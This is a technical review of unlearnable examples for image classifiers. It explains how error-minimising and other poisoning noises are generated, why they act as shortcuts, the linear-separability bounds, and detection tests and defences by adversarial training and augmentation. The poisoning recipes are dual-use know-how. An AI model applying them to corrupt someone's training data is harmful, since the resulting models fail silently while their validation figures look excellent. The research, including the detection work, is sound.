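# Unlearnable examples: detection, defences by augmentation and adversarial training, and proven budget bounds

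## What unlearnable examples are and who defends against whom

An unlearnable example is a training image with a small amount of noise added so that an image classifier trained on such images does badly on ordinary ones. The image keeps its correct label and looks unchanged to a person. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and proposed that people could add the noise to photographs before putting them online, so that a company that later collected them to train a model would learn nothing from them. Since then, some researchers have made noise that is harder to remove, while others have looked for ways to detect it or to learn from the images anyway.

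The publisher adds the noise before releasing the data, and the trainer collects the data and tries to learn from it. Papers disagree about which of them is the attacker. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), which extends the idea to models that handle both images and text, calls the publisher the defender and the trainer the attacker. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, call the publisher the attacker and the trainer the victim.

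### What each side can do

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. The publisher replaces an image $x$ with $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a list of 3,072 small changes, and leaves the label $y$ alone. No value may change by more than the poison budget, $e_p$. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le e_p$, where the maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest entry. The usual budget is 8/255, which is about 3% of the range, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale used in image files. Huang and colleagues took this limit from earlier work on adversarial examples, in which researchers treat changes of that size as invisible.

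The publisher acts first and only once. In the setting of Huang and colleagues, the publisher has full access to their own images but not to the rest of the training set, cannot influence training, and cannot revise the noise after release. The trainer then freely chooses the network, the training schedule and any processing of the images. This order favours the trainer, who can try several things on the same fixed data. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) lists one method that explicitly treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

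The publisher's advantage is that the trainer sees only altered data. A trainer would normally hold back some images, train on the rest and then check accuracy on the held-out images. Here those images carry the same kind of noise, so the measured accuracy is high. Zhu, Yu and Gao include this in their definition, calling a dataset unlearnable if a network trained on it scores very low on clean test images and very high on altered held-out ones. With the error-minimising noise that Huang and colleagues proposed, they measured 99.99% accuracy on the altered held-out images and 10.02% on clean ones, which is about what guessing would give on CIFAR-10's ten classes.

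They also tested what such a network had learned by adding the noise from an image of one class to a clean image of another. The network predicted the class of the noise 99.91% of the time and the class of the picture 0.00% of the time, so it had learned to classify images by their noise.

### Error-minimising noise

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss $\ell$, a number that is large when the network's answer for an image is wrong or unsure. An image with almost no loss produces almost no adjustment. Huang and colleagues reasoned that noise which drives the loss on an image close to zero in advance would leave the network with nothing to learn from that image. They find the noise by solving

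$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le e_p} \ell\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f'$ is a source model, a network that the publisher trains only in order to make the noise (a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers). The inner minimum searches for the noise on each image that makes it easiest to classify. The outer minimum trains the source model on the images with that noise. Both push the same number down, which is why people call this a min-min problem. The publisher solves it by alternating:

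1. Train the source model for a fixed number of steps, $M$, on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the weights still and go through the images. For each one, take $T$ small steps that change the noise so as to lower the loss, and keep every pixel value within $e_p$ of the original.
3. Measure the source model's error rate on the altered images. If it is still above a threshold $\lambda$, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop and release the images with their final noise.

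Step 1 has to use few weight updates compared with ordinary training, probably because a source model trained for long would reduce the loss by learning what cats and trucks look like, which would leave little loss for the noise to reduce.

Step 2 uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. The publisher computes the gradient, which tells how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction given by the gradient's sign. If a value has strayed further than the budget $e$ allows, the projection $\Pi_e$ clips it back. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, write the update in a form that serves for both directions:

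$$\delta^{(k)}=\Pi_{e}\Big[\delta^{(k-1)}+c\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k-1)}),y)\big)\Big].$$

With $c=-1$, the steps lower the loss and produce error-minimising noise. With $c=+1$, they raise the loss and produce ordinary adversarial noise, also called error-maximising noise. The two updates differ only in sign, but people normally add error-minimising noise to training data and adversarial noise to test images, where it makes a trained model misclassify them.

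In a toy case with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a linear model computes a score $w\cdot x$ and predicts its sign. The error-minimising noise is then exactly $e_p\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, and the error-maximising noise is the same pattern with the opposite sign. If all 3,072 weights have size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, the error-minimising noise moves the score by about 0.96 towards the correct class, because the small changes from each input coordinate add up. Noise of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by less than 0.02.

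### One pattern per class, or one per image

Sample-wise noise gives every image its own pattern, while class-wise noise uses one pattern for all images of a class, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten. To make class-wise error-minimising noise, Huang and colleagues keep one running pattern per class, apply it to each image of the class in turn, take a PGD step and carry the result over to the next image. They used 20% of the training set for this and all of it for sample-wise noise. Class-wise noise is also quicker to make, taking Zhu, Yu and Gao about 15 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, compared with about 90 for sample-wise noise. Huang and colleagues concede that a shared pattern is easier to discover.

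In the first experiments, Huang and colleagues altered the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Random noise and error-maximising noise did little harm when applied sample-wise. When applied class-wise, both stopped the network from learning much after about the 15th pass over the data, though a trainer could still avoid the effect of the random noise by stopping early, or reach about 50% accuracy under the error-maximising noise. Error-minimising noise held clean accuracy below 23% in both forms throughout training. The exact figure depends on the implementation. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.17% for a ResNet-18, compared with 94.45% for the same network on clean data.

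Huang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that, of the noises they compared, only the error-minimising kind worked sample by sample. This has not held up, because later versions of error-maximising noise work at least as well. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured 7.19% clean accuracy with it on a ResNet-18, which is below chance. The difference probably comes from how the noise is made. Fu and colleagues, for instance, test a targeted version, which pushes each image towards a particular wrong class instead of merely away from the right one. Since noise that raises the loss can also ruin training, and random class-wise noise can do so with no optimisation, the original explanation that the noise leaves "nothing left to learn" is incomplete. A simpler explanation that covers more of the cases is that the noise is a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the label and is easier to learn than the content of the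 picture. It is often so easy to learn that a linear classifier can sort the altered images without error.

Sample-wise noise may also be less individual than its name suggests. In the toy model above, every image of a class ends up with the same pattern even though the publisher computes them one at a time. Zhu, Yu and Gao looked for a similar effect in real noise by measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Error-minimising noise averaged 0.12 within a class and 0.002 between classes, which is a weak resemblance. NTGA, another sample-wise type, averaged 0.78 within a class. Autoregressive noise averaged practically zero and still works, so noise doesn't need this kind of resemblance to be effective.

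### The kinds of noise that recur

The literature tests the same handful of noises again and again, under a variety of abbreviations.

- **Random class-wise**, or Random(C): for each class, a coin flip decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by $e_p$. Making it for CIFAR-10 takes about three seconds.
- **Region-k**: the publisher divides the image into $k$ blocks and shifts each block by a constant colour, with a different set of shifts for each class. Region-16 has sixteen blocks.
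- **Error-minimising** (EM or Err-min): the min-min noise described above, with (S) or (C) for sample-wise or class-wise.
- **Error-maximising** (Err-max, AP or TAP): adversarial noise on training images that keep their correct labels.
- **RobustEM** (also REM): the noise that Fu and colleagues designed to survive adversarial training, by minimising the loss that remains after the worst small perturbation. It took Zhu, Yu and Gao about 50 hours to make.
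- **Autoregressive** (AR): noise in which each value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule.
- **NTGA**, short for neural tangent generalization attack: noise that the publisher optimises against a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, so that it carries over to other models.
- **One-pixel** (OPS): a large change to a single pixel.
- **Convolutional** (CUDA): a filter, different for each class, that passes over the whole image.
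- **Contrastive** (CP): noise aimed at contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching differently processed copies of the same image.

The one-pixel and convolutional methods do not keep to the usual budget, as Zhu, Yu and Gao point out, so results about noise of at most 8/255 do not automatically apply to them. The contrastive type exists because a trainer who uses contrastive learning can still extract useful representations from images with error-minimising noise and reach high accuracy, as Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*.

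### Adversarial training

The trainer's best-known countermeasure is older than the problem. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted classifiers that adversarial noise could not fool at test time. Their answer was to train on the worst small perturbation of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le e_a}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

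Adversarial training replaces the inner minimum in the min-min formula with a maximum, and it has its own limit, the adversarial budget $e_a$. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD with $c=+1$ to find a perturbation that raises the loss, adds it to the images, and updates the weights on the result. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, so the trainer repeats the search for every batch. Each update treats the perturbation as fixed even though it depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that the procedure lowers the maximum loss. Madry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which says that for continuously differentiable functions the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the maximum loss. They also observed the loss falling consistently in practice.

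A trainer with unlearnable data uses adversarial training to gain accuracy on ordinary images, and robustness is a by-product. The $x_i$ in the formula are now images that carry the publisher's noise, which the trainer's perturbation can counteract. If $e_a$ is at least as large as $e_p$, the perturbations that the trainer guards against include the one that cancels the noise exactly and restores the clean image.

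The two budgets are therefore limited for different reasons. The publisher has to keep $e_p$ small because people will look at the images. Nobody looks at the trainer's perturbed copies, so $e_a$ could in principle take any value, but a large one makes the classifier less accurate even on clean data. Each side also chooses its budget without knowing the other's. The publisher chooses before the trainer starts, and the trainer isn't told how much noise the publisher allowed.

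### Privacy tool or poisoning attack

The privacy argument for unlearnable examples starts from how companies collect data. Zhu, Miao and colleagues cite a press report that one technology company illicitly took more than three billion face images to build a commercial recognition system, and they note a growing number of lawsuits between data owners and machine learning companies. People whose pictures are in such a collection usually find out late, if at all. A user can add noise to a picture before uploading it, without the collector's cooperation, and still use it as a profile photo. On their project page, Huang and colleagues describe how an ordinary user might pick ready-made noise for the image's category and add it, eventually through an app.

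From the trainer's side, the same act is data poisoning. Zhu, Yu and Gao class it as an availability attack, meaning one that lowers a model's overall accuracy, and they count poisoning among the most serious security threats to deep learning. The min-min formula is the same whether or not the trainer has a right to the images. A hospital that trained on perturbed scans would lose accuracy just as a scraper would, even if its patients had agreed to share them. It might also deploy the model, since its own validation figures would look excellent.

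A single paper can contain both readings. In a 2026 paper that proposes a stronger version of the noise, Zhu, Miao and colleagues write of protecting private data from abuse, and a few pages later call the technique a clean-label data poisoning attack (the labels stay correct) and the publisher an attacker. Two of them, Yifan Zhu and Xiao-Shan Gao, also wrote, with a third researcher, the 2023 paper on detecting and defeating the noise.

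The standard experiments fit the poisoning story rather better. In most of them one party alters every image in the training set, which Huang and colleagues call an extreme case, and Zhu, Yu and Gao state that unlearnable examples only work when all the training data carries the noise. Someone who releases a whole dataset can meet that condition, but someone with a few hundred holiday photos can at most hope that their own pictures contribute nothing to a model that will train well on other people's. Individuals are better placed in face recognition, Huang and colleagues' case study, because each person is a class and may control most of the images in it. Even then, any photograph that went online before its owner started adding noise is still clean.

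## When added noise makes a dataset linearly separable

The common noises come from very different recipes, so if they all work as shortcuts, they probably share some property that makes them easy to learn. The usual candidate is linear separability. A linear classifier has, for each class $k$, one weight per pixel value (the list $w_k$) and a constant $b_k$. It computes the score $w_k\cdot x+b_k$ for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights and constants gets every training image right:

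$$w_{y_i}\cdot x_i+b_{y_i}\;>\;w_k\cdot x_i+b_k\qquad\text{for every image } i \text{ and every class } k\neq y_i.$$

Clean CIFAR-10 is far from linearly separable. Zhu, Yu and Gao therefore use the linear separability rate, the highest training accuracy that any linear classifier can reach on a dataset, so a rate of 100% means the dataset is separable. They measured 46.53% for clean CIFAR-10 and 31.71% for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but a hundred classes. Researchers usually estimate the rate by training one linear classifier and reporting its final training accuracy. Published figures are therefore lower bounds, and they differ by several points between research groups.

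### Separable noise and separable images

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone, giving each noise pattern the label of its image. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 100% accuracy for error-minimising noise, NTGA, targeted error-maximising noise and DeepConfuse, an older method in which a second network generates the noise. It reached 91.5% for untargeted error-maximising noise, while a linear classifier on clean images reached 49.9%. All the source models used ReLU, an activation function made of two straight pieces, which might have explained why a linear classifier could fit the noise so well. Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth Tanh function for the error-minimising and error-maximising noises, and the linear classifier still reached at least 92.7%.

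Random class-wise noise is automatically linearly separable, because there are only ten patterns, all of the same length, and each has a larger inner product with itself than with any other. Sample-wise noise has 50,000 patterns, and nothing in the methods used to generate them obviously makes them linearly separable by class.

A trainer never sees the noise alone. Isolating it requires subtracting the clean image, as Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, and a trainer who had the clean images wouldn't need the altered ones. The trainer can only examine the sum of picture and noise, which may not be separable even when the noise is. Suppose an image is a single pixel with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the publisher adds 0.03 to it in one class and subtracts 0.03 in the other. The noise is perfectly separable, but the altered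 pixels of the two classes overlap almost completely. If brightness is evenly spread, the best threshold is right 53% of the time.

More pixels help the publisher because a linear classifier can add up the noise over all 3,072 pixel values, while the picture's contributions to the same weighted sum largely cancel if the weights have random signs. The noise's part of the sum then grows in proportion to $d$, the number of pixel values, and the picture's part only in proportion to $\sqrt d$. With enough pixel values or enough noise, the altered images themselves should become linearly separable.

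### The theorem for random class-wise noise

Zhu, Yu and Gao prove this for random class-wise noise, whose entries are independently $+e_p$ or $-e_p$ with equal chance. Take any $N$ images with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, in $C$ classes. By their Theorem 4.1, the altered dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\,e_p^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The proof needs one tool, McDiarmid's inequality. If a quantity depends on independent random inputs, and changing input $i$ alone can move it by at most $c_i$, then the probability that the quantity exceeds its average by $\gamma$ or more is at most $\exp(-2\gamma^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$.

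1. **Choose the weights.** Write $v_k$ for the noise pattern of class $k$ and use the patterns themselves as the weights, with no constants. An altered image of class $y$ is $x+v_y$, so class $k$ gets the score $v_k\cdot x+v_k\cdot v_y$.
2. **Match the noise with itself.** For the correct class, the noise part of the score is $v_y\cdot v_y=d\,e_p^2$ exactly, because every entry squared is $e_p^2$.
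3. **Bound the match with other classes.** For $k\neq y$, the product $v_k\cdot v_y$ is a sum of $d$ terms, each $+e_p^2$ or $-e_p^2$ with equal chance, so its average is zero. Flipping one term moves the sum by $2e_p^2$. McDiarmid's inequality with $\gamma=d\,e_p^2/4$ gives a probability of at most $e^{-d/32}$ that the product reaches $d\,e_p^2/4$.
4. **Bound the picture's part.** The picture is fixed and the signs in $v_k$ are random, so $v_k\cdot x$ also averages zero. Flipping one sign moves it by at most $2e_p$, since no pixel value exceeds 1. With $\gamma=d\,e_p^2/3$, the inequality gives a probability of at most $2e^{-d\,e_p^2/18}$ that the picture's part reaches $d\,e_p^2/3$ in either direction.
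5. **Compare the scores.** If none of these unlikely events happens, the correct class scores more than $(1-\tfrac13)\,d\,e_p^2=\tfrac23\,d\,e_p^2$. Every other class scores less than $(\tfrac13+\tfrac14)\,d\,e_p^2=\tfrac7{12}\,d\,e_p^2$. Two thirds is eight twelfths, so the correct class wins.
6. **Add up the risks.** One image has $C$ chances to fail at step 4 and $C-1$ at step 3. Adding these over all $N$ images gives at most $NC$ times the bracket in the theorem.

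(Anyone who checks this against the printed proof will find two slips, a pair of swapped indices at step 5 and a 1/4 that should be 1/3. The result stands.)

Theorem 4.2 covers Region-$k$ noise. The argument is the same, except that there are only $k$ independent random signs per class, one for each block, so $k$ replaces $d$ in both exponents:

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-k\,e_p^2/18}+e^{-k/32}\right).$$

### What the bound gives for real datasets

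Zhu, Yu and Gao say that the altered dataset is separable when $d$ or $e_p$ is "sufficiently large". The budgets in the table come from putting real dataset sizes into the formula in Theorem 4.1 and are not published results.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pixel values | Budget at which the bound rises above zero | Budget for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 3,072 | 73/255 | 84/255 |
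| ImageNet, first 100 classes, 224 pixels | 129,395 | 100 | 150,528 | 12/255 | 13/255 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes, 224 pixels | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | 150,528 | 13/255 | 15/255 |

For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the exponent $d\,e_p^2/18$ is about 0.17, and the formula gives a lower bound of −845,000 on the probability of linear separability, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero. The bound becomes informative only near 73/255, where the noise shifts every pixel value by 29% of the range and is clearly visible. The bound is much stronger for ImageNet because its images have 49 times as many pixel values. The threshold for ImageNet is still above 8/255, but some experiments allow 16/255, and at that budget the theorem guarantees that random class-wise noise makes the dataset linearly separable with probability close to 1.

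The Region-$k$ bound is weaker still. The term $e^{-k/32}$ does not depend on the noise, so on CIFAR-10 the formula needs at least 420 regions however strong the noise is, while the versions in use have 4, 16 or 64.

In experiments, much less noise is enough. Zhu, Yu and Gao added random class-wise noise of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 and, using the weights from the proof without any training, classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. A trained linear classifier reached 100.0% accuracy. With Region-4, Region-16 and Region-64 noise, accuracy was 97.15%, 99.87% and 100.0%, respectively. Their claim that 8/255 is enough for CIFAR-10 therefore rests on the experiment, since the theorem gives no guarantee at that noise level.

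Most of the gap comes from step 4, which allows for the worst possible image, a blank white square with every pixel value at 1. The spread of the image's part of the score is proportional to the image's length as a vector, and an average CIFAR-10 image is only a little over half as long as a white one. Using that length lowers the threshold from 73/255 to about 39/255. Much of that length comes from average brightness, which a linear classifier can subtract through its constants $b_k$, and this lowers the threshold to about 18/255. Steps 3 to 5 also bound each score separately, although only the difference between two scores matters. Bounding the difference directly lowers the threshold to a little above 8/255. These are rough estimates for an average image, and high-contrast images need more noise, but they are close to the experimental result.

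The sum at step 6, known as a union bound, is also wasteful. It counts 500,000 image-class pairs as separate chances to fail, though photographs share broad areas of light and dark and so tend to succeed or fail together against a given pattern. This has a limited effect on the threshold, which depends on $NC$ only through its logarithm. Even with a single image and ten classes, the formula would require 34/255.

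However, the proof ignores clipping, which can make its guarantee fail. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so a real publisher must clip any that the noise pushes outside that range. In a white image, clipping removes the upward half of the noise. The guaranteed score of the correct class then falls from 2/3 to about 1/6 of $d\,e_p^2$, which is below what another class might reach, so step 5 fails. At a budget of 8/255, clipping affects only values within 3% of black or white, but at the budgets where the CIFAR-10 bound holds, it would affect a large share of the pixels. A publisher could avoid clipping by first squeezing all values into the range from $e_p$ to $1-e_p$, but this can change values by up to $e_p$ before any noise is added, so the total change could reach twice the budget.

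### How the rate rises with the poison budget

Zhu, Yu and Gao also measured the rate for CIFAR-10 with three kinds of noise at smaller budgets:

| Poison budget | Region-16 | Error-minimising, sample-wise | RobustEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 46.53% | 46.53% | 46.53% |
| 1/255 | 67.85% | 76.63% | 55.44% |
| 2/255 | 89.06% | 93.15% | 61.29% |
| 4/255 | 98.32% | 99.87% | 69.03% |
| 6/255 | 99.65% | 99.97% | 74.62% |
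| 8/255 | 99.87% | 99.99% | 78.49% |

A quarter of the usual budget raises the linear separability rate for error-minimising noise from 46.53% to 93.15%. Above 4/255 the rate can barely rise further, so a value near 100% is little help in estimating how much noise the publisher used. These small budgets become important when the trainer's adversarial training cancels part of the noise, because the effect then depends roughly on the noise that remains.

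The result also depends on the model used to generate the noise. At 8/255, sample-wise error-minimising noise gives 99.99% when generated with a ResNet-18, but 89.43% with a VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

RobustEM becomes steadily more separable but remains far from linearly separable, although it takes the most computation of the three to make. It is still effective, since a ResNet-18 trained on it reached only 25.30% accuracy on clean images in the experiments of Zhu, Yu and Gao. The altered images therefore do not need to be linearly separable to be unlearnable.

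### Does noise have to be separable to work?

Yu and colleagues tested their proposed explanation for why the noise works by building linearly separable noise from scratch. They gave each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered random points around it, one for each image. They then expanded each coordinate of a point into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and scaled the result down to an average size of 6/255. The procedure doesn't use the images and takes under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise on their hardware. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the synthetic noise reached 13.54% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 19.93% when trained with error-minimising noise and 94.69% when trained on clean data. The synthetic noise also worked on the larger images in the first hundred classes of ImageNet, where it lowered the same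 network's accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%.

From this they concluded that linear separability is sufficient. One of their own control experiments contradicts the claim as worded. When they left out the patches and used separable noise in which every pixel had its own value, test accuracy stayed high. They had trained with random cropping and flipping, which move the noise around and probably make such fine-grained noise unusable to the network. Random class-wise noise, another counterexample, makes CIFAR-10 fully separable, but in tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao, a DenseNet-121 (a deeper convolutional network) trained on that data still reached 80.63% accuracy on clean images. So separability helps, but the noise also has to remain usable after the trainer's processing, and the network has to rely more on the noise than on the picture.

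Noise can make a dataset unlearnable without being linearly separable, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed with autoregressive noise. They repeated the test of Yu and colleagues on newer kinds of noise, using a linear classifier trained for 500 steps. It reached 39.58% accuracy on autoregressive patterns, lower than the 53.88% it reached on clean photographs, and at least 99.9% on every other noise they tried. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive version of CIFAR-10 got only 13.77% on clean images. The noise is not unusually strong, since the limit on the total length of the pattern works out at an average of about 4.6/255 per pixel value.

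Three groups have run the test on the altered images, and two of them also ran it on the noise alone. The third is Zhu, Miao and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on why unlearnable examples work. The table gives a linear classifier's training accuracy in percent.

| CIFAR-10 with | Noise alone, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Noise alone, Zhu, Miao and colleagues | Altered images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Altered images, Zhu, Miao and colleagues | Altered images, Zhu, Yu and Gao |
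|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 53.94 | 47.99 | 46.53 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100 | 99.32 | 100 | 99.37 | 99.99 |
| Error-maximising | 100 | 86.53 | 62.40 | 56.96 | 80 to 82 |
| RobustEM | 100 | 92.97 | 77.21 | 81.46 | 78.49 |
| NTGA | 100 | 99.94 | 31.48 | 95.02 | 97.39 |
| Autoregressive | 39.58 | 42.09 | 53.97 | 48.13 | 46.96 |

The rates for clean data differ by seven points between columns, so it makes sense to compare noises only within a column. All three groups found that autoregressive noise raises the rate less than half a point above that of clean images. For NTGA, one group got 31.48%, far below the rate for clean data, while the other two got 95% or more. The low figure looks like the result of a difference in the data files or the training rather than a property of the noise.

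Error-maximising noise and RobustEM are realistic versions of the one-pixel example. Their patterns are mostly or entirely separable on their own, but a linear classifier fails to pick them out once they are added to images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plotted the weights that a linear classifier learned from these altered images and found that they resembled those learned from clean photographs. The researchers suggest that the noise varies too much from image to image for the classifier to isolate it.

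Autoregressive noise differs in that two patterns of the same class point in unrelated directions, so no single set of weights can match both. The patterns share only the rule that ties neighbouring values together, which a convolutional network can check with a small filter that slides across the image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a two-layer convolutional network separates these patterns. They propose that the common property is simplicity, which most often takes the form of linear separability. This is more plausible than the original claim but vaguer, since what counts as simple depends on the network.

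Zhu, Miao and colleagues go further. They doubt that separability explains much, and offer an account based on mutual information instead. Over nine kinds of noise, they compared the linear classifier's accuracy with the loss of test accuracy in a ResNet-18. The rank correlation was 0.03 for the noise alone and 0.28 for the altered images, where 1 would mean identical orderings. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison covered only nine kinds of noise, all of them effective. It can show that separability doesn't rank working noises by strength, but not whether separability distinguishes them from harmless ones.

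### When clean images are already separable

Everything so far has depended on clean CIFAR-10 being hard for a linear classifier, which is partly due to the number of images relative to their dimension. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that $N$ points in $d$ dimensions are linearly separable under any two-way labelling if they are in general position and $N$ is at most $d+1$. General position here means that no point is a weighted average of the others, where weights may be negative. The same reasoning works for any number of classes. For each class, a linear classifier has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, the weights and the constant. Requiring a score of 1 on the images of that class and 0 on the others gives $N$ equations, which have a solution whenever $N\le d+1$, even if the labels are meaningless. With $2(d+1)$ points, half of all two-way labellings are still separable.

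CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, about sixteen times the limit of $d+1=3{,}073$, so its low separability rate is informative. The 100-class ImageNet subset that Yu and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use has 129,395 training images by the latter's count, but at 224 by 224 pixels its limit is 150,529. A linear classifier should therefore fit the clean subset perfectly, and its separability rate would be 100% before anyone added noise. The same is true at any resolution from 208 by 208 pixels up. The full ImageNet training set would reach this point at about 654 by 654 pixels.

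Real images may not quite be in general position. Exact duplicates with different labels would break the condition, and so would too many greyscale pictures, whose three identical colour channels confine them to 50,176 dimensions. A classifier trained for a few passes may also fall well short of the perfect fit that exists. Still, the measurements are consistent with the expected trend. TinyImageNet's standard training set has about eight images per pixel value, compared with sixteen for CIFAR-100. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured a clean rate of 49.38% on TinyImageNet and 31.71% on CIFAR-100, even though TinyImageNet has twice as many classes (200).

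The same counting affects the test on noise alone. Suppose a publisher gives each of the 129,395 images its own random pattern of coin flips, regardless of class. At 224 pixels the patterns are almost certain to be in general position, so a linear classifier can fit them to the labels without error, even though they carry no information about the labels. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, random sample-wise noise like this did little harm. For large images, a more useful test would be to fit the classifier to the noise on some images and check whether it also correctly classifies the noise on the others.

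## Detecting a poisoned dataset with linear, two-layer and deep networks

A trainer cannot detect unlearnable examples from held-out accuracy, because the held-out images carry the noise too. The trainer can instead check whether the training data are linearly separable. If a classifier that is far too simple for the task still fits the data, the labels can probably be predicted from something other than the pictures. Zhu, Yu and Gao built a test on this idea, added a second test that uses a deep network, and described the pair as the first detection methods aimed at unlearnable examples. Both tests classify a whole dataset, not individual images.

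### Training accuracy as the alarm

In the first test, Simple Networks Detection, the trainer trains a very simple network on the entire dataset and checks its training accuracy. The network is either a linear classifier or a two-layer network with as many hidden units as an image has pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If the accuracy is above 70%, the trainer treats the dataset as poisoned, and otherwise as clean. The test requires no clean images or knowledge of the noise.

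With the linear classifier, a 70% threshold separates clean CIFAR-10 (46.53%) from the version with sample-wise error-minimising noise (99.99%), but does not detect autoregressive noise (46.96%). On CIFAR-100, where clean images score 31.71%, the linear classifier also misses error-maximising noise (37.41%) and RobustEM (40.25%).

A two-layer network detects the autoregressive noise, scoring 96.75% compared with 57.33% on clean images. This is probably because its hidden units can set negative filter responses to zero before adding them up, which stops them from cancelling the positive ones. A filter matched to a class's rule for neighbouring values gives zero wherever the noise obeys that rule. On another class's noise, it gives positive values in some places and negative values in others. A linear classifier can only add these values up, so it gets roughly zero in both cases.

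Zhu, Yu and Gao report, without giving figures, that three-layer networks fit clean data so well that clean and poisoned datasets become hard to tell apart with this test.

The two-layer network has a milder form of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, it has about 9.5 million adjustable numbers for 50,000 images, so with enough training it could probably fit the clean images completely. Its score of 57.33% therefore depends on how the researchers trained it. This dependence is clearer on TinyImageNet, where the two-layer network reached only 7.24% on the clean images and the linear classifier reached 49.38%, even though a two-layer network of this width can reproduce any linear classifier. The difference probably comes from augmentation, which means randomly changing the images during training. By default, Zhu, Yu and Gao cropped and mirrored images at random, and for TinyImageNet they also altered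 colours and blanked out patches.

The 70% threshold thus applies to one training recipe. The paper gives the starting learning rate for this test (0.01) but not the number of passes over the data. Even the linear figures are only lower bounds, as the conference version by Zhu, Yu and Gao states. Anyone who trains for longer should find out what accuracy the network reaches on similar clean data before using the threshold.

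### Why augmentation breaks the linear test

Zhu, Yu and Gao turned to two-layer networks partly because random cropping and mirroring easily destroy linear separability. The usual augmentation for CIFAR-10 shifts an image by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrors it half the time, so every image can appear in 162 versions. A linear classifier then has to match the noise in all of them with a single set of weights.

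For random class-wise noise, the displaced copies are practically unrelated to one another. Weights that match all of them pick up $\sqrt{162}$ (about 13) times as much interference from the picture. By this rough estimate, noise of 8/255 helps the linear classifier about as much as noise of 0.6/255 would without augmentation. Augmentation should weaken region noise less, since its blocks are several pixels wide and still mostly overlap after a small move.

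A trainer can avoid the problem by turning augmentation off for the test, which is run separately from the real model's training. The linear test then detects error-minimising noise again, but it still misses autoregressive noise.

### Shifting the pixel values

The second test, the Bias-shifting Noise Test, uses a deep network and tries to spoil the pictures while leaving the noise usable:

1. Split the dataset at random into a training part and a held-out part.
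2. Add 0.5 to every pixel value in the training part, or subtract 0.5 from every value.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images without augmentation.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out images, which keep their original brightness. Above 70%, treat the dataset as poisoned.

On clean CIFAR-10, the network gets 42.12% after an upward shift and 49.08% after a downward one. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, it gets 100.0% and 97.85%, even though the shift is sixteen times as large as the noise.

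Zhu, Yu and Gao say that a shift of 1 would wipe out the image, which implies that they clip pixel values to between 0 and 1. With clipping, an upward shift of 0.5 turns everything brighter than mid-grey white and moves the rest into the bright half of the range. The network trains on these washed-out pictures and then has to classify pictures with normal brightness.

The noise survives because adding the same number to two neighbouring pixel values leaves the difference between them unchanged. Clipping erases the noise where the image turns white, but most kinds of noise cover the whole image and repeat the same information across it, so the remaining parts are enough for the network to recognise it. The held-out images therefore still contain the pattern the network has learned.

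Some of the picture's edges also survive, so clean data still score 40% to 50%, compared with 10% for guessing. The test works when the noise is easier to learn than what is left of the picture. Zhu, Yu and Gao report this as an experimental observation and do not prove it.

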